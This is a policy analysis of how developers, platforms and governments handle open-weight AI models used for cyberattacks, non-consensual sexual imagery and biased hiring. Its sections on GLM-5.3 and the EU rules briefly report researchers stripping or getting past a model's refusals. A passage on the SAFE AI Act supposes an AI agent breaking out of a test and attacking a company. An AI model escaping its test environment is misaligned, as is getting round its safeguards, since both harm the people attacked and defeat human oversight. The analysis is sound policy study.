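The new method's success is harder to apply to larger models or to hiring. The experiment used BERT-tiny, which has about 4 million weights, compared with 117 billion in OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model. Henderson and colleagues called the experiment small and said further work would have to test bigger models and other kinds of fine-tuning. They were worried that a government hostile to minorities could adapt a model to identify people of a certain religion or sexual orientation from their writing, and were not concerned with hiring. Employers usually already have each applicant's name and work history, so a model that can't infer gender from subtle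 clues would do little to stop an employer determined to discriminate.

Their measure also uses a generous baseline, because it compares the downloaded model with starting from nothing. An adversary who finds one model hardened can download another. Measuring marginal risk would mean replacing the random weights in the formula with the best model the adversary could already get. For a new release of ordinary quality, the difference would often be close to zero even without hardening.

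The result with pronouns left in also suggests that if a randomly initialized model can learn to identify gender from ten ordinary biographies, downloading pretrained weights adds almost nothing to that ability. The weights would add more where the clues are faint or the adversary has fewer examples.

### Why refusals are a weak barrier

Safety training rarely stops a screening model from discriminating, even when the request is explicit. In the Indian study, researchers asked the models outright to choose between a man and a woman. Llama 3.1 avoided choosing in 6% of cases, and no other model did so in more than 1.5%.

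About 2% of the advertisements stated a preference for men or women, which many countries prohibit. The models mostly followed these preferences. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi measured agreement between the stated preference and the model's choice, corrected for chance, and found scores from 0.55 to 0.92, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. An employer who wanted to discriminate could therefore have mostly done so by writing the preference into the advertisement, without tampering with the model.

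Instructions that never mention gender can also have a large effect on how often a model recommends women. When the researchers told Llama 3.1 to adopt a disagreeable personality, it recommended women only 11% of the time, compared with more than 95% for a personality high in openness to experience. With the disagreeable personality, it also refused more often, citing concerns about discrimination. All of these results came from the same weights, so checking the weights alone would not have revealed how an employer was screening applicants.

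In most real screening, a model receives no openly discriminatory request that it could refuse. It scores one CV at a time, and the discrimination becomes visible only when somebody compares scores across groups. An employer can also use a proxy for the trait it wants to avoid, such as gaps in work history, which may reflect illness or time spent raising children. A request to mark down gaps sounds like ordinary recruitment. Embedding models can't refuse any request, because they produce only lists of numbers.

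### How employment law reaches employers and vendors

Employers are much easier to hold responsible than anonymous hackers or makers of sexual deepfakes, because they can be identified and usually have records of whom they rejected. American law prohibits employers from discriminating by race, sex, age, disability and several other traits, whether or not they use AI. It covers both deliberate discrimination and "disparate impact", in which a seemingly neutral selection method puts one group at an unjustified disadvantage. Plaintiffs in disparate-impact cases don't have to prove intent to discriminate, so an employer can be held liable if a model it downloaded turns out to be biased.

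Federal enforcement has weakened, however. In 2022, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces these laws, published guidance saying that using AI did not change employers' duties. The government removed the guidance in January 2025, though Wilson and Caliskan note that the underlying laws stayed the same.

On 8 December 2026 the EEOC voted 2–1 to rescind the selection standards in its 1978 guidelines, including the four-fifths rule, according to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*. Employers can still be liable for disparate impact under the main federal employment law. Employers and courts can also still calculate impact ratios, but the EEOC no longer offers 0.80 as a benchmark. The same day, it voted to stop requiring large companies to report the race and sex of their workers each year. It had used those figures for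 six decades to look for signs of discrimination, NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule* (2026) reports.

That leaves more of the work to private lawsuits and the states. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit that began in 2023, job applicants allege that Workday's AI tools discriminated against Black people, women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. Workday, which supplies recruitment software to employers, denies this and says its tools don't make hiring decisions.

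Judge Rita Lin refused to dismiss the case in 2024. In June 2026 she also let claims under California law proceed, because Workday had allegedly taken part in the discrimination from its California headquarters. She allowed a claim that the software used signs such as employment gaps to screen out people with disabilities (Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026). These rulings mean that a vendor may have to answer for a screening tool in court, but they don't establish that Workday's tools discriminated.

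More than 15,000 people have joined the age-discrimination part of the case. On 10 November Workday asked the court to break up that group, arguing that there was no evidence its AI features had scored most of them. The court will hear the request on 9 March 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026).

Workday also argues that applicants reported the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features as from nearly 500 that had not. Comparing the two sets of employers makes sense, but reports of rejection and silence are weak evidence because most applications fail anyway. A biased tool could change who gets through while the people left out report the same experience. A convincing comparison would need the selection rates for each group of applicants. Workday says the data that the two sides exchanged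 doesn't include applicants' ages, which makes such a comparison difficult for the age claims.

*AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims since 1 October 2026. New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023, with penalties of up to $1,500 a day for each violation. But Wilson and Caliskan point out that companies can avoid disclosure if they use the tool alongside human decision-makers, and that companies decide for themselves whether they qualify. A human reviewer who trusts the model's ranking may do little to correct it.

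The European Union's AI Act classes recruitment systems as high-risk and requires them to be assessed before use and monitored afterwards. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for these duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them by up to 16 months. The classification depends on a system's purpose, so it applies to a company that builds a screening tool from downloaded weights, even though someone else trained the model.

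An employer that downloads and adapts a model itself also has no vendor to share the blame. That makes it clearer whom to sue, but applicants first have to find out that a model screened them. Claims Journal reports that there have been few lawsuits over these tools so far, which experts think is partly because many applicants don't know when employers use them. A model running on an employer's own computers is especially hard for outsiders to notice, since no supplier can reveal its use.

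## What developers, hosting platforms and governments have done

Developers can delay or withhold a model's weights, hosting platforms can remove files, and governments can regulate the developer, the tool or the user. Most measures aimed at open-weight models take effect earlier than employment law, which applies to an employer's decisions whichever model it used to make them. Few developers, platforms or governments measured the harm before and after they acted, so there is more evidence of whom each measure can reach than of how much harm it prevented.

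### Eleven days for GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and said it would publish the weights in about two weeks, after selected security partners had tested the model in controlled settings. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Baptista and Chen that, as far as he knew, no Chinese developer had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. Z.ai published the weights on 25 August, 11 days after the announcement and, according to noze, three days early.

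Z.ai wanted to use the 11 days to strengthen its safeguards. It described software to screen risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. It also planned to reserve the most sensitive security functions for verified users. Of these measures, only the training stays with the model when someone downloads it. Z.ai acknowledged at the launch that it could not control how people changed or used the model once the weights were public, Axios reports. A month later, Fasano and colleagues got round the model's refusals in most of their trials.

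The delay also gave defenders a head start, but it was short compared with the 90 days that Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for software flaws, normally gives a software maker to fix a flaw before publishing the details. Z.ai said that its GLM models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious. That total covers all flaws found by the day of the announcement, so it doesn't show what the partners fixed during the delay.

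OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models, and neither has set an end date for this restriction, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Anthropic's partners had access to Mythos Preview for more than four months before anyone could download a model that built exploits about as well.

### Testing, licences and withholding

A delay is more useful if the developer has measured how dangerous users could make the model. OpenAI did this before releasing gpt-oss by training a version of it to be more dangerous, and few other developers have done the same. Such a test does not change the released weights, so it reduces risk only if the developer would cancel or change the release after a bad result. Because gpt-oss passed, nobody has seen whether OpenAI would have done so. The British and American institutes that tested Kimi K3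 before its release had no power to stop it.

Developers can ban harmful uses in a licence with almost no effort. Stable Diffusion's 2022 licence banned a list of harmful uses, and Meta's rules for its Llama models prohibit unlawful employment discrimination and the creation of malicious code. To enforce these terms, the developer has to find the user and sue. That threat may deter an identifiable company with assets from using a model for discriminatory hiring, but it does little to deter a ransomware gang or a teenager making sexual images of a classmate.

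GLM-5.3's licence follows the permissive MIT licence almost word for word, noze found, but adds one condition. A company that sells access to the model as a service must pass a security review by Z.ai before any commercial use if its group has revenue above $10 billion in any 12 months. Z.ai decides what the review covers.

The condition applies to the largest cloud companies, which are well placed to monitor customers for abuse, but not to smaller hosts or people who run the model privately. The smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, has a plain MIT licence that requires no review. By 2 September people had downloaded it 441,348 times, against 94,403 for the full model. Flash can still do harm, since an Anthropic researcher used it to build a working exploit for about $20.

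Withholding the weights is the only measure by developers that keeps every safeguard in place. For hacking, this protection lasts until somebody else publishes a comparable model. In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that gap at four to seven months. Anthropic's partners used their head start to find thousands of flaws, but finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until the software's maker fixes it and users install the fix. The benefit therefore depends on how many of these fixes users installed before August.

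### Civitai and Hugging Face

In May 2025 Civitai banned models that imitate real people. It had previously hosted tens of thousands of them, while banning sexual images of real people. The company cited new legislation, including the US Take It Down Act, signed that month, and the EU's AI Act. Payment companies were also pressing Civitai, which had tightened its rules on sexual content in April to satisfy them, but its card processor still stopped serving it in May.

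Users saved many of the files. 404 Media found more than 5,000 models on Hugging Face, about one-seventh as many as the 34,439 celebrity models that Hawkins and colleagues had counted on Civitai. More must survive on private computers and in closed groups. But a newcomer can no longer search Civitai for an actor's name and download a model of her, and many makers of NCII are casual users who may not look much further. Nobody can say how much abuse the ban prevented without a count of images made before and after it.

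Hugging Face also prohibits sexual content made without consent, but it has enforced its rules unevenly. In 2022 it blocked downloads of GPT-4chan, the language model trained on hate speech from the forum 4chan, after researchers objected to it. Four years later, AI Forensics found "virtually no safeguards" against tools for making NCII on Spaces, where visitors run models in a browser, according to Engadget. Of the sexual requests that AI Forensics' decoy tools received, 6.7% targeted a minor. That is about

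1,081 × 0.73 × 0.067 ≈ 53

requests in a week.

The wording of the two rules explains part of the difference. A moderator applying Civitai's rule only has to recognise that a model imitates a real person. Hugging Face's rule depends on what someone makes with an adapter and whether the person depicted agreed, which a moderator can't tell from the adapter itself. Civitai's rule is easier to enforce, but it also bans harmless parody and models that people make of themselves.

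The same difficulty is worse for language models. Hugging Face hosts thousands that no longer refuse requests. A security engineer and a criminal could download the same one, so no rule about the file's content would separate the two users.

### Laws against sexual deepfakes

The Take It Down Act makes it a federal crime to publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, including a realistic fake. The penalty is up to two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor. Since 19 May 2026, websites and apps that mainly carry users' content have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the removal rules. In April 2026, an Ohio man pleaded guilty in what prosecutors described as the first conviction under the Act.

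One conviction shows that prosecutors can use the law, but it is little evidence of whether the law deters people. The Act covers only publishing an image or threatening to publish one, so someone who makes a fake of an adult and keeps it has not broken this law. An adapter is not an image, so a woman who finds a model of herself on a hosting platform can't use the 48-hour rule to have it removed and has to rely on the platform's own policy.

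In England and Wales, sharing a sexual deepfake of an adult became an offence in January 2024, and creating one or asking someone else to create it became an offence in February 2026, after the Grok scandal. The 2026 law matters more for open-weight models because it applies even to people who never share an image. Police still have to learn that the image exists, usually because the maker showed it to someone or because officers searched a phone for another reason.

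Britain's Crime and Policing Act 2026 covers supplying tools designed to create fake nude images. It also makes it a crime to possess or share an image generator made or adapted to produce child sexual abuse material, with a maximum sentence of five years. It is one of the few laws under which model weights can themselves be illegal to possess. The Act also lets authorised testers check whether a model can produce such material. Developers had avoided this test because producing the material, even in a test, was an offence.

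The European Union has taken a broader approach. In May 2026 the European Parliament and the member states agreed to add nudification to the AI Act's banned practices. The ban covers systems meant for making non-consensual intimate imagery or child sexual abuse material, and people who use a system for that purpose. It also covers systems that a company puts on the market without reasonable measures to prevent such use, which could affect developers of general image generators. Companies had until 2 December 2026 to comply, so it is far too early to look for an effect.

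"Reasonable measures" will be hard to define for open weights, because the developer can only filter the training data or try to make safety training last. If regulators expect filtered training data, the rule will cover the choice of what to train on, which Kamachee and colleagues consider the most important decision. The rule will change very little if regulators accept a filter that users can switch off. Because the ban applies to AI systems, one could also argue that weights or an adapter alone fall outside it until somebody builds an app around them.

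Websites for making or sharing sexual deepfakes are easier to act against than models run at home because they depend on businesses that can be found. Nudification websites, for example, have to advertise and take payments. San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 of them in August 2024, and several then shut down or stopped serving California. The leading forum for sexual deepfakes closed in May 2025, saying that a service provider had withdrawn its support.

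### The EU's rules for open models

The AI Act is also the main law in force that treats open-weight developers as a separate group. Every developer of a general-purpose model sold or given away in the EU must write technical documentation for regulators, give information about the model to companies that build on it, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of its training data. The Act exempts developers of free and open-source models from the first two duties, on the reasoning that publication already supplies much of that information.

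The exemption does not apply to a model that poses "systemic risk". Its developer must evaluate it, try to reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft, whether the weights are open or closed. Under the Act, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The European Commission can also designate a smaller model because of what it can do.

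This threshold may miss some strong open-weight models. Training takes roughly six operations for each token and each weight in use. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion weights but uses only 40 billion of them at a time, so its developer would reach the threshold after about

10²⁵ / (6 × 40 × 10⁹) ≈ 4.2 × 10¹³ tokens,

or 42 trillion. Alibaba reported training Qwen3, a leading open-weight family of 2025, on 36 trillion. A model of GLM-5.3's design trained on that much text would fall just short, before counting the later training that gave GLM-5.3 its skill at exploits. The Commission's power to designate models by ability is therefore more useful here than the arithmetic.

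These duties usually don't apply to people who modify a model. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model normally becomes responsible as its provider only if they use more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Anthropic's researchers used far less than that to remove GLM-5.3's refusals. The rule spares hospitals and small companies paperwork they couldn't manage, but it also exempts people who upload copies with the refusals removed.

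Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to examine models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can order a developer to stop offering an open-weight model in Europe, but it can't retrieve copies that Europeans already have.

Different parts of the Act cover the three harms. The code of practice on the systemic-risk duties lists cyberattacks among the dangers developers must assess. The new ban covers NCII, and the rules for high-risk systems, which the May agreement postponed to December 2027, cover biased hiring. The ban and the high-risk rules apply whether or not the underlying model is open.

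### What Congress is considering

In 2024, the NTIA advised the US government to monitor open-weight models. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan encouraged such models in July 2025. By August 2026, however, the government was reviewing the most advanced models as part of their release, and what to do about open ones was still a big unanswered question, according to Knight (2026) in *The Powerful Chinese AI Model Experts Warned About Is Here*.

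Three bills would turn such reviews into law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). None has passed. If they don't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The regulator could still order changes to a closed model after approving it, but approval would be the last chance to prevent downloads of an open-weight model.

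The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican and two Democratic backers, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before any use, including internal use. The Commerce Secretary's power to issue emergency orders halting a model would take effect almost immediately, while most other provisions would take 18 months to start. Such an order could end misuse of a hosted model the same day, but if the weights had already been published, it could only stop further official downloads.

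The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. This fits a case where an AI agent breaks out of a test and attacks a company, but it fits poorly when a criminal downloads a model and tells it to attack, because the user intended the attack.

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the mildest of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. The original version, introduced in July, scaled its duties to the developer's size and focused on the largest developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Size is a reasonable guide to who can train a frontier model from scratch, but duties based on size would miss a small company that downloads such a model and trains it further.

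None of these bills targets sexual deepfakes or biased hiring. Small, old image generators produce most non-consensual sexual imagery, and a model that screens job applicants doesn't have to be advanced to be biased.

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party warned in a joint report of 20 November that Chinese open-weight models are already in wide use across the American economy. Their examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, according to Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*. The committees found that companies use the models because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best, and because the United States has no competitive alternative at the same price. They compared this with the telecoms equipment of Huawei and ZTE, which American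 carriers kept buying after a 2012 warning and which Congress later had to pay billions of dollars to remove.

The committees recommend keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. This protects the government against flaws or hidden behaviour in a model it depends on, but does not stop criminals from using the same model. The report's first group of recommendations is to build an American alternative, which means releasing more open weights. According to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026), a bill that was advancing in September would also promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

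The committees also want the government to know which models are running where. If that led to records of which companies use which models, it could also help job applicants, because one obstacle to hiring lawsuits is that people don't know a model screened them.

### The case for controlling release

Supporters of release controls point out that a developer can't revoke access to a downloaded model, as Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) explains. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview because it expected other models to catch up and wanted trusted defenders to have its capabilities first. Supporters consider a delay of a few months worthwhile, even if a longer one isn't possible.

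Most supporters of release controls don't want to keep weights closed forever. Many experts favour staged release, with each step depending on evidence that the model is safe. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues for similar caution. His company sells closed models, so it would gain if customers came to see open ones as dangerous.

The weak point of staged release is the final stage, when the weights are published. Offering a model as a closed service first can show how people misuse it with its safeguards on, but not what they will do once they can remove them. If the model would be dangerous without safeguards, more months of good behaviour with them on don't make its weights safe to publish. The delay helps only if people use it to fix software vulnerabilities or to develop safeguards that still work after the weights are downloaded.

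### The case for controlling use

Opponents of release restrictions would leave the weights available and act against people who use them to do harm. One argument is that a hospital and a criminal gang can use the same model to find software flaws, so restricting it affects both. Z.ai argued that small security teams and volunteers who maintain free software should have strong defensive tools without depending on a few closed providers. "An open world cannot have only open attack surfaces," the company wrote. It offered to audit selected projects and give their maintainers access. Knight reports that Guillermo Rauch, who runs the web-hosting company Vercel, told his followers that GLM-5.3's low cost would be a boon for defensive work.

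Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change says the clearest reason for open models is to prevent a mass concentration of power, and would treat the technology as a public good. If only a handful of companies hold the best weights, they decide who may use them, at what price and for what purposes. Hugging Face's engineers encountered this on a small scale when closed models refused to help them analyse an attack on their own systems. A licensing law could concentrate power further, because large companies can afford a long approval process more easily than small ones can.

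Open weights reduce this dependence but don't end it. Running the largest models takes hardware that most people can't afford, and only very well-funded developers can train them. A country that relies on free models from Chinese companies also depends on those companies continuing to publish them, which is part of what worries the House committees. Jensen Huang wants the United States to release more open models of its own. He too has a commercial interest, because his company, Nvidia, makes the chips that people use to run them.

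Supporters also compare open models with Linux, the free operating system whose code a large community inspects and repairs. The comparison is only partly right, because nobody can find a dangerous ability by reading a model's weights the way a programmer can find a mistake by reading code. A correction also reaches only the people who install it, and a criminal has no reason to install a corrected model.

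Controlling use works when police, a court or a platform can reach the person responsible, and much of the disagreement depends on whether they can. An employer has an address and keeps records. A school usually learns within days which boy circulated a fake picture of a classmate. But a ransomware gang may work from a country that won't extradite its members, so controlling its use of a model means, in practice, making computer systems harder to attack.

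### Which measure reaches which harm

| Measure | Cyberattacks | NCII | Biased hiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed or staged release | Gives defenders time to repair software | Victims have nothing to repair | Allows some testing, though bias depends on the employer's set-up |
| Testing a tampered model | Measures what an attacker could gain | Useful for new image and video models | Says little, since employers rarely need to tamper |
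| Licence terms | Criminals ignore them | Anonymous users ignore them | Can deter identifiable companies |
| Withholding weights | Works until a rival publishes an equal model | Old generators remain good enough | Employers can use a closed model with similar biases |
| Removal by hosting platforms | Slows people who can't modify a model themselves | Makes models of particular people harder to find | No obvious file to remove |
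| Laws on images and nudification tools | Don't apply | Reach publishers, app makers and, in the UK, people who create images | Don't apply |
| Government approval of advanced models | Could stop a dangerous first release | Misses small, old generators | Misses ordinary screening tools |
| Employment law | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | Applies whatever model the employer used |

Release controls are therefore most useful against cyberattacks, because defenders can make use of a delay. They could still matter for non-consensual sexual videos, because better video generators are still arriving and developers can filter the training data of each new one. For still images, the apps, hosting platforms and payment companies are more promising targets. Hardly any measure aimed at model weights would help job applicants rejected through discriminatory hiring.

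### Copies already made and releases from elsewhere

A developer that withdraws an open-weight model can remove only its own page. In August 2024, Runway deleted Stable Diffusion 1.5, which it had published on Hugging Face. Other users had copies, and the model was soon back on the site under another account.

Popular models spread faster than any regulator could act. Eight days after GLM-5.3's release, people had downloaded its two versions about 536,000 times in total. Others had already published compressed copies that run on cheaper machines, and one of these copies had 74,544 downloads. Z.ai's model card for GLM-5.3 later listed 37 such versions. Download counts don't measure the number of users, but no one could recall the model even if only a few hundred independent copies existed.

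National borders also limit control over future releases. If the MONITOR Act became law, American developers would need approval, but a Chinese company could still publish weights from China. Congress could order Hugging Face, which is based in New York, to remove them. Determined users could then download them from a Chinese platform such as Alibaba's ModelScope, though casual users might give up. If the foreign model were as good as the one the US government had blocked, the restrictions would mainly burden American developers and law-abiding users.

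On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, partly to prevent misuse. AsiaOne reported that month in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* that the draft would exempt technology already published in open-source releases or papers and simplify licensing for open-source exports. Foreigners could also keep using restricted Chinese models through websites and apps. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk.

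The exemption reflects the fact that published weights can't be controlled, so the draft's effect depends on how officials treat a model's first release. If they approve nearly every model, Chinese developers will keep supplying the world with open-weight models, and an American approval law will restrict mostly Americans. If they refuse the most capable models, they will slow the spread of hacking ability more than any bill in Congress could, but companies abroad whose products depend on future free releases will lose access to them.
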